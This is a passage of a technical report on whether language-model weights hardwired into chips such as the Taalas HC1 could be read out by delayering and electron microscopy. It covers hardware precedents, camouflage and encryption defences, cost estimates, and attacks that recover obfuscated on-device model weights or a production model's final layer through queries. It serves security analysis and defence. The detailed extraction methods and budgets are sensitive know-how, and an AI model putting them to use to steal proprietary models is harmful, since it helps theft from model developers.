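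IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025) estimates that someone with a focused ion beam and equipment for removing layers could extract the memory's contents in days. The manufacturer agrees that the attack works but stresses the effort and "significant expense" (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*). The chip's next revision, A4, didn't fix the weakness. Other chips use the same memory design and are probably vulnerable too, but at the time of the announcement, IOActive hadn't tried the technique on other vendors' antifuses or at other process nodes.

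The most useful lesson for hardwired models is that extraction is a much greater risk when all devices share the same secret. IOActive (2025) sees little added risk when every device has its own key, because an attacker who destroys one device learns only that device's key. Hardwired weights are a shared secret because every chip made from the same masks contains them, so one successful readout would reveal the model in all of those chips.

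### Recovering a circuit

Someone reading fixed logic has to reconstruct a circuit. In 2008, Karsten Nohl, David Evans and two members of Berlin's Chaos Computer Club did this for the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card that transit systems used for tickets, including London's Oyster card. The manufacturer had kept the card's encryption method secret for 14 years while selling more than a billion units. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* explains how the team recovered the method from the chip.

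The team dissolved the plastic cards in acetone, which left chips of about one square millimetre. They polished away the six layers and photographed each one through an optical microscope. The chip tilted slightly during polishing, so some pictures cut across several layers, and the team combined several sets of pictures to get a complete image of each layer. The chip had several thousand logic gates of only about 70 types. Once the team had found one example of a gate, software could find every other copy in the images.

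The team reconstructed only the part of the chip that held the cipher. They knew that the cipher needed a 48-bit register and a number of XOR gates, and they found both in one corner. They traced the connections there by hand and caught their mistakes by repeating the work and checking for statistical properties the cipher should have. Scripts written afterwards found over 95% of the metal connections automatically. The team worked out the remaining details, such as the order in which the key and card number enter the cipher, by observing and manipulating the communication between cards and a reader.

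The recovered cipher was so weak that an attacker with 64 reconfigurable chips could try every possible key in under 50 minutes. But the images didn't contain each card's key, which is stored in flash memory. The team recovered a method of calculation, which is closer to a model's architecture than to its weights.

The whole MIFARE cipher takes up the equivalent of about 400 simple gates, less than twice the 243 in the unit for a single weight in Li's fixed-logic design. Manual tracing can't scale to a billion weights, and a script that misses up to one connection in twenty would be far too inaccurate. The MIFARE work therefore offers little evidence that anyone could read a large model from fixed logic.

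### Checking a chip against its design

Puschner and colleagues compared four chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm generations, with altered design files. The 28 nm node is the newest among these cases, and all three changes that the software missed were on the 28 nm chip.

This was easier than reading an unknown chip, because the design files showed what should be in every position. The software only had to decide whether each logic cell looked like the expected one. An analyst comparing an HC1 with Meta's published weights would have a similar advantage after working out how the weights were laid out. Someone reading a secret model would have to identify each value without an expected answer.

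The misses at 28 nm still suggest that image quality could be a problem for an HC1, which has finer features and about 850 times the area that the team evaluated on the 28 nm chip. But a ROM cell that can take only 16 forms may be easier to classify than a cell from a large library of logic gates.

### What researchers publish

Public research has mostly covered older nodes. Karadağ and colleagues surveyed 187 papers and found 40 on chip reverse engineering that disclosed the node. Most of these covered chips between 180 and 28 nm, nodes that manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Another 39 papers didn't name a node.

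Only four papers covered FinFETs, transistors in which the current flows through a thin upright fin. Manufacturers introduced them at 22 nm in about 2012, and the HC1's 6 nm process uses them. No paper covered the newer gate-all-around transistors, which have the gate on every side of the channel and entered production around 2022.

The gap matters less for weights in metal than for a complete netlist. An analyst reading vias and wires doesn't need to recognise the transistors below them, so wire spacing is more important. The tightest wires repeat roughly every 90 nanometres in TSMC's 28 nm process and every 40 in its 7 nm process, on which the HC1's 6 nm process is based. The HC1's finest wiring is therefore a little over twice as dense in each direction as a 28 nm chip's, so imaging the same area takes about five times as many pixels.

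The reliability of the published methods is also hard to judge. Karadağ and colleagues looked for code, images and other material released with the papers and found 30 packages, but five were no longer accessible. They could test the results of 18 papers and reproduced the key results of only seven. Most of the other attempts failed because images, labelled data or scoring tools were missing, so the original results may well be correct. Still, an analyst planning an HC1 readout couldn't rely on a published error rate or expect to download software that works.

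The survey doesn't show everything people can do, because it covers only peer-reviewed work on recovering and analysing netlists. That excludes theses like Lanieri's, company reports and papers that only read a memory. Secrecy also hides some work. Only 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7% of those with industry affiliations came with public material, compared with 19% of the rest. Karadağ and colleagues also note that these methods are used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain checks, and a government laboratory that could read a 6 nm chip would have little reason to announce it.

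### What commercial laboratories can image

Companies that analyse chips commercially work on much newer products. In 2023, the Canadian company TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and concluded that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the phone's main processor with a 7 nm process. Analysts identify a process by measuring the size and spacing of transistors and wires, so TechInsights can expose and resolve features about as small as those in the HC1. But these measurements need only small samples of the chip, so they don't show that the company could image a whole layer without gaps.

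DiBattista and colleagues' work on 10 nm chips is better evidence on that point, because they removed layers across the full die. If Intel made the chips, their features were nearly the same size as the HC1's. Manufacturers name their nodes differently, and Intel's 10 nm process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7 nm one.

Multi-beam microscopes could then image such a layer in about a day, if they perform as ZEISS says. Public sources therefore offer evidence that the preparation and the imaging are each feasible at about the right feature size, but they don't include a case in which someone combined the two and decoded a large memory from the result. Commercial or government laboratories may have done so privately.

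### How the precedents compare with an HC1

The table compares the amount of data in each case with the HC1's estimated 32 billion bits. The RP2350 figure is an upper limit based on the chip's entire antifuse memory, about 8 kilobytes.

| Case | Achievement | Node | Bits recovered | Bits in an HC1, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOActive's ROM | Read bits set by masks | Not stated | About 131,000 | 240,000 |
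| AMD microcode | Read bits set by masks | 130 nm | About 740,000 | 43,000 |
| Lanieri's ROM | Read bits set by masks, still encrypted | Not stated | 1.67 million | 19,000 |
| Flash (Courbon and colleagues) | Read electrical charge | 350 and 210 nm | 5,120 in the timed image | 6 million |
| RP2350 antifuses | Read damaged insulation, two bits at a time | 40 nm | At most about 65,000 | At least 490,000 |
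| MIFARE Classic | Recovered logic | Not stated | No stored bits; a cipher of about 400 gates | Not comparable |
| Puschner and colleagues | Checked layouts against designs | 90 to 28 nm | No stored bits; 37 of 40 changes found | Not comparable |

An HC1 differs from the mask ROMs mainly in scale. The physical principle is the same if the HC1 stores its weights in vias or wires, as its patent filings suggest. If each HC1 cell holds four bits, the gap is smaller in cells than in bits. The chip would then have about 8 billion cells, or 4,800 times as many as Lanieri's ROM.

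IOActive's team ran semi-automatic software on each of 64 sections of its ROM, and Lanieri guessed some missing vias from the surrounding pattern. Nobody could give 8 billion cells this much attention, so an HC1 readout would need software that handles nearly all the damage and ambiguity by itself. HC1's finer features also make each cell harder to read.

The HC1 also differs in kind from the three mask ROMs. Each of their cells has two possible states, while an HC1 cell may have 16. Intel's old four-size transistors and the Pentium II's merged contacts show that people can read cells with more than two states, but those features were far larger than the HC1's. Encryption, which made so much work for Lanieri's colleagues, is another difference in kind, and Taalas hasn't said whether the HC1 obscures its weights in any way. A language model can tolerate errors that would ruin a program or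 a key, which helps the analyst.

Reading flash or antifuses is a different problem because the stored values aren't visible in the chip's structure. Laboratories have done it, which shows that they can detect very subtle differences between cells, but reading the HC1 wouldn't require this if its weights are in metal. Recovering fixed logic differs from reading any of these memories, and the MIFARE cipher is too small to show whether the recovery would scale to larger circuits.

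In none of these cases did anyone read mask-set values from a FinFET chip, even over a small area. Someone could try this without processing a whole HC1. Ten thousand of its cells would fit in a square about 32 micrometres wide, which an SEM could capture in a few images per layer, and they could check the result against Meta's published weights.

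## Design measures against readout

A supplier with a secret model could design the chip to obstruct any stage of a readout. Chip designers have proposed such defences for decades, mostly to protect logic circuits and encryption keys. Hardwired weights are harder to protect in one respect, because a copied model still works with some weights wrong, and a defence therefore has to hide nearly all of them.

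### Look-alike connections

Camouflage makes different values look the same in an image. *Covert Gates* (Shakya, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known version, which uses dummy contacts. A thin film of insulator interrupts the metal plug, so the plug looks like a working contact but carries no current. A single layout can work as any of three logic gates, depending on which contacts are real. A camouflaged NAND gate has four times the area, 5.5 times the power consumption and 1.6 times the delay of an ordinary one.

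A ROM could use the idea without extra transistors. In a cell like Ankhdjet's, the designer could put a via on both the plus line and the minus line and make one or both of them dummies, so that all cells would look alike. However, according to *A Tutorial on Design Obfuscation* (2021), modern processes form vias in the same step as the wires, so it is questionable whether a manufacturer could make deliberately broken ones. The tutorial adds that dummy vias may not fool the best laboratories anyway. *Threshold-Dependent Camouflaged Cells to Secure Circuits Against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2016) likewise criticises dummy contacts for relying on imaging not to improve.

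Structures that look identical still differ electrically, and passive voltage contrast may reveal the difference. In their antifuse attack, Zonenberg and colleagues found that the two states differed by more than 100 grey levels. But Shakya and colleagues made contacts between 100 nanometres and 2 micrometres wide, some of them dummies with a 10-nanometre film of oxide inside, and saw no difference between real and dummy contacts in any SEM image. Their samples were simplified stacks of gold and oxide, however. In a finished chip, charge could drain from a real contact into the circuit below, which should make a dummy easier to spot.

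Another proposal uses magnesium for the real connections and magnesium oxide for the dummies. When the analyst exposes the magnesium to air, it oxidises and the two look the same. Shakya and colleagues point out that the inventors published no images to confirm this, and that magnesium wiring may not be reliable. A laboratory might also avoid exposing the chip to air. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026), a conference talk, presents a system that combines ion milling with an SEM, because carrying samples between machines contaminates them.

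Analysts can get around camouflage in logic circuits without a better microscope. They list the possible functions of each ambiguous gate, and software finds an input for which the candidate circuits give different outputs. They try that input on a working chip, discard the candidates whose outputs don't match the chip's, and repeat. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Obfuscating the Interconnects*, found that this method defeats schemes that camouflage only part of a chip. They propose adding dummy wires and vias throughout the chip, which adds an average of 25% to power, 19% to delay and 33% to area.

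Partial camouflage would protect a language model even less. In the earlier example, the weights are whole numbers from −7 to 7 with a standard deviation of 2.5 steps. If the analyst replaces every unreadable weight with zero, the average squared error for those weights is 2.5² = 6.25, which is 75 times the 0.083 from rounding. Hiding 1% of the weights would add only three-quarters as much error as quantization already did. The designer would have to camouflage most of the array to seriously degrade the copied model.

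An analyst who can reach a working chip's test circuits could also recover the weights by querying it. Manufacturers need these circuits to check each die, and the circuits often let a tester set the inputs of an internal block and read its outputs. The analyst could activate one input at a time and work out the weights without any images. To prevent this, a supplier would have to destroy the test access after use. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) reports that attackers reconnected test circuits that manufacturers had disabled by blowing a fuse. The paper recommends placing the test interface on the neighbouring die, so that cutting up the wafer severs it.

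### Values set by doping

A supplier could instead store the weights as differences in doping. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an SEM could distinguish all four doping combinations in a purpose-built chip after its layers were removed down to the contacts, although some researchers had assumed an SEM couldn't show such differences. This took at most 16 times as many images as a metal layer. At the multi-beam speed calculated earlier, 16 times the work of imaging an HC1 layer with 5-nanometre pixels would take about eight days, assuming the instrument can produce the same contrast.

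Whether imaging reveals a difference in doping depends on which part of the transistor was altered. Sugawara and colleagues detected the type of doping in the large regions on either side of the gate. Shakya and colleagues instead altered the channel under the gate, in a layer only about 5 nanometres deep, to make transistors that are permanently on. Neither an SEM nor a focused ion beam revealed which ones they had altered. A chemical stain, which worked for Kömmerling and Kuhn, might still reveal them, so an SEM image that shows no difference doesn't prove that the values are safe.

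If no imaging method worked, the analyst would have to measure cells electrically, one at a time, which would take about 15,000 years for 8 billion cells at one minute each. Doping in the channel may therefore be the most promising form of camouflage for a ROM, but nobody has shown that it works on a FinFET, where manufacturers control the switching voltage mainly through the metal in the gate. The published record for this kind of camouflage covers only logic gates. *Scalable IP Mimicry* (2025) calls the gates designed by Shakya and colleagues the state of the art because the literature contains no successful attack on them. The lack of published attacks is weak evidence, since few researchers may have tried.

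A company like Taalas would also lose much of its commercial advantage by using doping, because it could no longer add each model late in manufacturing, when the wiring is made.

### Scrambled order and stacked dies

When a chip's data is scrambled, an analyst can still see every value but doesn't know where each belongs. Kömmerling and Kuhn found that the scrambling in smart cards was mostly a simple reordering of lines, which they could spot in the wiring. An analyst can find any fixed order the same way if the chip itself has to undo it. A designer could use a new order for each model so that knowledge of one chip wouldn't carry over to the next, but this would require extra wiring.

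The chip could instead receive the column order as a secret after manufacture. A matrix with 4,096 columns has more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ possible column orders, so an analyst can't guess the right one. But if the secret model started as an open one, the analyst can match each scrambled column to the most similar column in the public file. This works because reordering the columns doesn't change their contents, a weakness that researchers have exploited in software, as described below.

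Stacking another die on top of the one with the weights makes sample preparation harder, because the analyst would have to grind away the upper die without tilting the surface of the lower one. This would ruin more samples and take more time, but the analyst could still reach the weights. Zonenberg and colleagues describe cheap attacks on processors with a separate memory die in the package, in which an attacker puts needles on the wires between the dies and records the data. These attacks wouldn't work on hardwired weights, which never travel between dies. The supplier would pay for bonding and testing the stack, and would have to cool a 200-watt chip through a second piece of silicon.

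### Shields and sensors

Secure chips often have a mesh of fine wires above the circuit. While powered, the chip checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits, and it should erase its secrets if it finds one. Kömmerling and Kuhn got past several meshes, including one in a product whose data lines extended a few micrometres beyond the protected area. In general, a focused ion beam can drill between the mesh wires, or cut a window and reconnect the loose ends around it. Sensors for light or for a missing protective layer proved to be of little use.

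Erasing works best in larger devices that store their secrets in battery-backed SRAM, where cutting the power or triggering a sensor destroys the data. A smart card has no battery, so an attacker can disable the alarm before switching the card on.

Mask ROM is harder to protect than either, because its values are permanent, with or without power. A battery could keep a sensor running, but the sensor could not erase them. The analyst can also dissolve the package of a spare chip that has never been switched on. To protect the weights, every chip the customer receives, including those in storage, would need a sensor that can physically destroy the weight-carrying layers across the whole die.

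Even without power, a mesh complicates automatic image analysis. Kömmerling and Kuhn observed that etching proceeds unevenly through it and leaves its pattern visible in the layers below. An analyst can limit this effect by polishing instead of etching, or avoid it by working from the back of the chip.

### Encrypting the weights

Encryption would allow the analyst to read every cell correctly and still learn nothing without the key. The chip must then decrypt each weight whenever it uses it, because storing the decrypted weights would require as much rewritable memory as the model itself. The HC1 uses nearly all its weights for every token:

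8 billion weights × 4 bits × 17,000 tokens a second = 544 trillion bits a second

PRINCE, a cipher designed for speed, takes about 8,000 gates in a version that handles 64 bits per clock cycle. Assuming a billion cycles per second, one circuit decrypts 64 billion bits per second, so the chip would need 8,500 of them. At four transistors per gate, they would add about 270 million transistors, or 0.5% of the HC1's 53 billion.

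That is misleadingly cheap, because it assumes that all parts of the model share the same decryption circuits. The chip would have to send weights to them from all over the die, and hardwiring is supposed to avoid moving weights. The alternative is to put the circuits next to the weights. But the model's 32 layers work one after another, so with a single user, the circuits of 31 layers would be idle at any moment. Each layer would still need a full set:

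32 × 270 million ≈ 8.7 billion transistors, or 16% of the chip

With AES, the standard cipher, the circuits would be roughly eight times as large per bit and wouldn't fit on the chip at all.

Encryption could also prevent Taalas from storing a weight and multiplying by it in the same transistor. If each cell selects a ready-made product, an encrypted cell would select the wrong one, so the chip would have to read and decrypt the stored bits before multiplying. Li counts 1,180 gates for a unit that multiplies by any 8-bit weight and adds up the results. The HC1 would need 136,000 such units per layer at the same clock speed. Across all 32 layers, they would take up 39% of its transistors. The true figure would be lower because units for 4-bit weights are smaller, and the HC1 would need no extra transistors for multiplication if it already has ordinary multipliers, as Pai thinks.

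The power needed for decryption is harder to estimate. If each gate used one femtojoule (a millionth of a billionth of a joule) per block of 64 bits, it would draw about 68 watts, a third of what an HC1 card uses now. An encrypted chip would hold a smaller model and run hotter. It would keep most of its speed advantage, because 544 trillion bits (68 terabytes) a second is nearly ten times what the fast memory beside a processor delivers.

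Combining all the weights in a column with the same secret four-bit mask is simpler and takes hardly any circuitry. However, the analyst can try all 16 possible masks and keep the one that gives the usual spread of values around zero.

If the cipher is good, the security of the weights depends on the key. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend giving each device its own key, but this isn't possible with mask-set weights, because every chip has the same encrypted pattern and needs the same key to decrypt it.

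A physically unclonable function only partly solves the problem. This circuit derives a number unique to each chip from tiny, random differences between chips, so the chip doesn't have to store the number. Li suggests adding one for models that cost more than $50 million to train. The supplier could use each chip's number to encrypt the shared key separately for that chip. But a running chip still has to recover the shared key to use the weights, and an attacker who captures the key from one chip can decrypt the weights of all of them.

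The place where the key is stored decides how hard it is to capture:

- In mask ROM, the analyst reads it along with the weights.
- In antifuses, the attack by Zonenberg and colleagues took one day of preparation and a few hours with an ion beam, once they knew the memory's layout. They advise against assuming that any memory on a chip is unreadable.
- In SRAM, the key disappears when the power goes off, and here a sensor does have something to erase. The attacker has to work on a running chip.

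SRAM loses its contents when the power is off. A battery could preserve a key stored there, or the supplier could send the key over a network each time the chip starts, encrypted so that only the chip can read it. Sending the key would let the supplier cut the customer off, which is much of what the customer wanted to avoid by having the chips delivered.

Zonenberg and colleagues also recommend scattering the cipher among ordinary logic, which made Lanieri's encrypted ROM so much work. But an encrypted HC1 would need about 270,000 copies of the decryption circuit beside its weights, and these would be easy to spot.

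### Keeping part of the model back

The supplier could hardwire most of the model and keep a small, necessary part in erasable memory or on its own server. An attacker who read out all the hardwired weights would then still lack that part.

Keeping the withheld part of the model on a server is safer, but it slows the chip. If every token needs a 20-millisecond exchange with the server, the chip can produce at most 50 tokens a second for one user instead of 17,000. The customer would also see everything sent to and from the server. If the withheld part is a single matrix with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 suitably varied exchanges are enough to calculate it exactly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the final layer of commercial models under harder conditions, using ordinary queries and no access to the rest of the model. OpenAI and Google have since added defences.

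On-chip memory preserves the chip's speed but has little room for weights. Li suggests keeping 30–40% of the weights in SRAM, mainly so that the owner can update them. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors. For an 8-billion-weight model with 4 bits per weight, storing 30% would take 58 billion transistors, more than the entire HC1 has. One of Llama's 32 layers has about 218 million weights and would take 5.2 billion transistors, or a tenth of the chip's total. An adapter would take far fewer, but a customer without it still has a complete base model.

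Withholding one layer is probably not enough to protect the model. Researchers have removed many of the later layers from open language models and, after brief retraining, lost little accuracy on question-answering tests. The earliest layers seem to matter more. But even if one of those is missing, the customer has the other 31 layers and a working chip whose answers show what the whole model should do. An HC1 produces about 1.5 billion tokens a day, nearly seven for every weight in the missing layer.

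*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested retraining in a very small experiment, using a frozen language model with 160 million weights and a small add-on that sorted news articles into four topics. An attacker retrained one 64-by-64 matrix in the add-on with 500 steps of 64 examples each. The defence was to release the add-on at a reduced scale, which slows this kind of training. The attacker could cancel the effect by taking larger steps, unless the scale was exactly zero. A scale of zero stopped this training method, but the paper doesn't claim that it would stop others. Replacing 4,096 numbers in a topic classifier is much easier than replacing a layer of a language model, so the experiment mainly shows that removing information from a model doesn't by itself make the loss permanent.

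More relevant evidence comes from software that protects models on phones and computers. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the device's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It is too slow to run a whole language model. In several systems, it therefore disguises the weight matrices, lets an ordinary GPU multiply by them and corrects the results. If W is a matrix, R a secret mask and x the input:

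x(W + R) − xR = xW

The GPU computes the first term and the protected part subtracts the second. A hardwired chip could do the same, with the disguised matrix W + R in its ROM and a small secure circuit for the correction, so the array would not need to decrypt anything.

Computing xR with a fully random R takes as much work as the original multiplication, so designers use masks with a simple structure, or just reorder and rescale the columns. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, one common kind of structured mask cuts the correction from 16.8 million multiplications to about 65,000, but the structure also helps an attacker. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that all the common disguises leave the direction of the columns largely intact, so an attacker can match them to the columns of the public model from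 which the secret one was made. A little further training then corrects the remaining errors. With typically less than 1% of the original training data, their attack produced close substitutes for models protected by three recent systems.

One of these, ArrowCloak, was a response to an earlier attack, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks it in a different way. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in related systems that prepare their masks in advance. Zhou and colleagues propose stronger disguises. With these in place, the substitutes were on average only as good as those an attacker could build without seeing any weights. They tested the disguises only against their own attack, which they did not adapt to the new defence.

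It is uncertain how far this carries over to a hardwired chip. The attack combines several differently masked versions of the same matrix, which are available because the software systems change their masks regularly. A ROM would give the attacker only one version. Masked weights might also not fit into three or four bits. Most importantly, the attack needs a public model that resembles the secret one, and the attacker would not have one if the supplier trained the model from scratch and never released a related model.

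Nobody seems to have measured how much of a hardwired language model a supplier would have to withhold. Llama 3.1 8B would again be a suitable test model. Researchers could delete one or more layers, train replacements on the original model's answers, and record how performance recovers as training increases.

### Delay and prevention

The table separates defences that add work to a readout from those that could make its result useless.

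| Defence | Stage it obstructs | Main cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy vias | Reading the values | Unusual manufacturing steps | Delay, unless voltage contrast fails |
| Values set by doping | Reading the values | Slower change of models | Delay; channel doping might prevent readout |
| Scrambled order | Putting the values in order | Extra wiring | Delay |
| Stacked dies | Removing the layers | Bonding and cooling | Delay |
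| Meshes and sensors | Opening a running chip | A metal layer, perhaps a battery | Little for mask ROM; useful for keys in SRAM |
| Encryption | Using the values | Roughly a sixth of the transistors or more | Prevention for as long as the key stays secret |
| Withheld part | Using the values | SRAM area or a slow connection | Depends on how hard the part is to retrain |

No published test of these defences involves a physical array of billions of cells. Patnaik and colleagues worked in layout software, and six of the circuits they camouflaged have between 3,263 and 16,169 gates each. Shakya and colleagues photographed individual transistors and contacts. Zhou and colleagues came closest in number, attacking disguises on models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but those weights were in a computer's memory. A supplier who relied on any of these measures for a chip like the HC1 would be the first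 to try it at that size.

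## The time, money and skill a readout needs

A laboratory reading hardwired weights does some of the work once for each base die and repeats the rest for every different die. If F is the cost of the one-time part, R the cost of reading one die, and D the number of different dies that hold the model:

total cost = F + D × R

The one-time work is finding the layers that hold the weights, developing a way to expose them, working out how the cells encode values and how the circuits address them, and building the decoding software. The repeated work is buying chips, delayering and imaging them, and correcting the results.

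Most of the expert work is in the one-time part. The Next Platform reports that only two metal layers change between models, which suggests that reading a second model on the same base die would require only D × R. A new base die would require repeating most of the one-time work, though a laboratory could reuse its layer-removal process if the manufacturing process stayed the same.

Further copies of the recovered weights cost almost nothing. A trillion 4-bit weights fill 500 gigabytes. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) gives a 2023 disk price of about $11 per terabyte, so storing a copy at that price costs about $5.50.

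### The one published estimate

Li gives the only known published estimate for a hardwired language model, based on the proposed 28 nm design. Li estimates that extraction would cost at least $50,000. The equipment would cost $500,000 to $2 million to buy or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. The work would take three to six months and require doctoral-level knowledge of semiconductor physics.

Li did not extract weights from any chip. Li's estimate cites *The state-of-the-art in semiconductor reverse engineering* (Torrance and James, 2011), by two engineers at the Canadian company Chipworks, as a documented cost of reverse engineering encryption chips. The paper's abstract describes it as an overview of techniques. An earlier paper by the same engineers, *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (Torrance and James), includes a detailed case study of an encryption chip but no cost figures.

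Li's figures are also hard to reconcile. Renting equipment every day for three to six months would cost roughly $450,000 to $1.8 million, about as much as buying it. The $50,000 minimum pays for only five to ten days, so it makes sense only if the laboratory needs the expensive machines for a small part of the project.

Li's comparison with ordinary hardware is also inconsistent. The cost of copying weights from a GPU is $2,000 in the abstract and $1,000 in a chart, while the text lists no equipment cost and less than an hour of work. This is why Li describes the increase in cost as 25-fold in one place and 50-fold to 500-fold in another.

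The minimum could still be about right for some chips. At the ROM density Li assumes, each bit takes up a square about 350 nanometres wide, so 20-nanometre pixels would probably be fine enough. At 100 nanoseconds per pixel, one layer of the projected 520-square-millimetre die would take a day and a half to image and cost at most $15,000 in rent. At the much slower pace at which Puschner and colleagues imaged their 28 nm chip, the same layer would take more than two years and cost at least $4 million.

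Li also gives one estimate of how the cost changes with model size. A model with 7 billion weights would need eight different dies instead of one, each holding four of the model's layers, so the part of the cost that repeats for each die would be eight times as large.

Li considers the added cost a practical deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train. That seems optimistic for the upper end, because an attacker could reuse $2 million of equipment on the next model.

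### Microscope prices and working speeds

Recent purchases suggest that Li's range covers ordinary microscopes but not the fastest ones. Mississippi State University received more than $700,000 for one SEM (*MSU faculty members secure grant for region’s first advanced scanning electron microscope*, 2025). Temple University received $3.3 million for a three-beam system built around an SEM (Temple University, 2025). Collins and colleagues put the price of a 61-beam SEM at about $4 million.

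Researchers ran the same 61-beam machine for 326 days to image a cubic millimetre of human brain, which provides a check on the manufacturer's speed claims. They cut the tissue into 33-nanometre slices and imaged it with 4-nanometre pixels. A cubic millimetre contains about 30,300 such slices of one square millimetre each, so the machine covered about 93 square millimetres a day. At that pace, one HC1 layer would take nearly nine days.

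ZEISS's brochure figures for its 91-beam model imply less than a day for the same layer and pixel size, so the brain project was about eleven times slower. The newer machine has about 50% more beams, which explains a small part of the difference. The brain project also had to handle tens of thousands of delicate slices, so a chip laboratory might do better. Even so, the brain project's pace is a safer basis for planning than the brochure figures, because researchers sustained it for most of a year.

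Faster machines are possible. *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) shows a 1.7-billion-pixel image of a delayered graphics processor, taken in 0.6 seconds with 5-nanometre pixels. At that rate, imaging an HC1 layer would take just over three hours of exposure, plus the time to move between images.

### From one die to fifty

With 20 billion weights on each of Taalas's next-generation chips, a model with a trillion weights would need 50 different dies. If each had the HC1's area, and one layer took the 9.4 days calculated earlier for a single-beam SEM:

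50 dies × 9.4 days = 470 microscope-days

Ten microscopes could finish in 47 days. A smaller model needs fewer dies. The Next Platform guessed that DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would need about 35 cards.

The 470-day estimate assumes 10-nanometre pixels, which may be too coarse for the new chip. With twenty billion weights on 815 square millimetres, each weight has about 0.04 square micrometres, a square about 200 nanometres wide, compared with 320 nanometres on the HC1. To get as many pixels per weight as 10-nanometre pixels give on the HC1, the laboratory would need pixels of about 6 nanometres, which would raise the total to nearly 1,200 days.

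The number of layers matters just as much. If the weights are in two metal layers and the vias between them, the laboratory has to image three layers of each die. Reading three samples of each die, to correct errors by majority vote, triples the work again. The table shows the microscope-days for all 50 dies on one machine. The brain-project column uses the number of pixels the 61-beam machine captured per day.

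| What the laboratory images | Single beam, 100 ns per pixel | Multi-beam, brain-project pace | Multi-beam, ZEISS's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 10 nm pixels | 470 | 70 | 6 |
| One layer, 5 nm pixels | 1,900 | 280 | 25 |
| Three layers, 5 nm pixels | 5,700 | 840 | 75 |
| Three layers of three samples, 5 nm pixels | 17,000 | 2,500 | 225 |

The most thorough readout would take a single-beam microscope 46 years, but ten multi-beam microscopes working at the brain project's pace could finish it in about 250 days. It would produce nearly 15,000 terabytes of images. At $11 per terabyte, the disks to store them would cost about $160,000, far less than the microscopes.

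Failed samples add little to the imaging time, because a laboratory can inspect a surface quickly and discard a bad one before starting a long scan. They mainly use up chips and preparation time. If half the samples fail, getting three good samples of each of 50 different dies requires 300 chips, or six complete sets. A spare chip that holds one part of the model can't replace a damaged chip that holds another.

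If nine samples in ten fail, the laboratory needs 1,500 chips, or 30 complete sets. The failure rate is probably the largest uncertainty in the calculation, because no published source gives one for delayering a whole 6 nm die of this size.

### A rough budget

These figures allow a crude estimate of the total cost. Assume that the one-time part takes twelve specialists a year at $250,000 each, and that the laboratory buys one SEM and one multi-purpose system at the prices the two universities paid, plus $2 million of polishing and etching equipment. For the repeated part, assume that technicians cost $200,000 a year, chips cost $10,000 each, half the samples fail, and the laboratory does the most thorough imaging in the table at the brain project's pace.

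| Item | One die | 50 different dies |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists (one-time) | $3 million | $3 million |
| Basic equipment (one-time) | $6 million | $6 million |
| Multi-beam microscopes | $4 million for one | $40 million for ten |
| Technicians | $0.25 million (five for three months) | $4 million (twenty for a year) |
| Chips | $0.06 million for six | $3 million for 300 |
| Total | About $13 million | About $56 million |

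The work on 50 dies would take about two years if the laboratory finished the one-time work before starting the rest, and less if the two overlapped. Some of the technicians would correct data. If the software flagged one cell in 100,000 and each took five seconds to check, a trillion weights would take about 14,000 hours, or nearly eight years of full-time work for one technician.

Most of the money goes on microscopes, which the laboratory could reuse or may already own. At ZEISS's pace, one multi-beam machine would be enough for all 50 dies, and the total would fall to about $20 million. A second single-die model on the same base die would cost about $300,000 for a laboratory that already had the equipment and had decoded one model.

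The budget could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but a large state could afford even $150 million. The Next Platform puts the cost of training models in the billions of dollars, and $56 million is about 6% of the cost of training a billion-dollar model.

### Automating the image analysis

Few people can do the expert work, so software that reads chip images without new tuning for each chip would make a readout easier. The best recent evidence comes from *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Segment Anything Model 2, Meta's general program for outlining objects in pictures, to trace the metal wires in SEM images. The images came from 48 metal layers of 14 chips, with nodes from 200 down to 20 nm.

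Standard training rewards a program for labelling each pixel correctly. But a one-pixel gap can cut a wire in two, while a slightly thick wire does no harm. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training for joining separate wires or breaking continuous ones. Their error rate also counts only mistakes that would change the circuit.

Meta's unmodified program had an error rate of 75.6%. After training on images from seven chips, the adapted version reached 0.72% on other images of the same chips and 5.53% on seven chips left out of the training. The best earlier method the team could reproduce had an error rate of 22.25% on the left-out chips. A final version trained on all 14 chips reached 0.62%.

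If the software misread 0.62% of an HC1's weights, about 50 million would be wrong. By the earlier estimate, those misreads would add nearly twice as much error as the quantization, which is probably too much for a good copy. However, the software was tested on wires in irregular circuits, while the cells of a ROM repeat on a known grid. Gehrmann and colleagues left vias out because existing methods already detect them reliably. That reliability would help an analyst if the HC1 stores its weights in vias.

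The gap between 0.72% and 5.53% also shows how much it helps to train on images from the target chip, which makes the HC1 more valuable as a source of labelled images. Training on the full dataset took about 69 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, so it isn't a large expense either. Gehrmann and colleagues have published the trained models, which run on consumer hardware, but could not publish most of the images for legal reasons.

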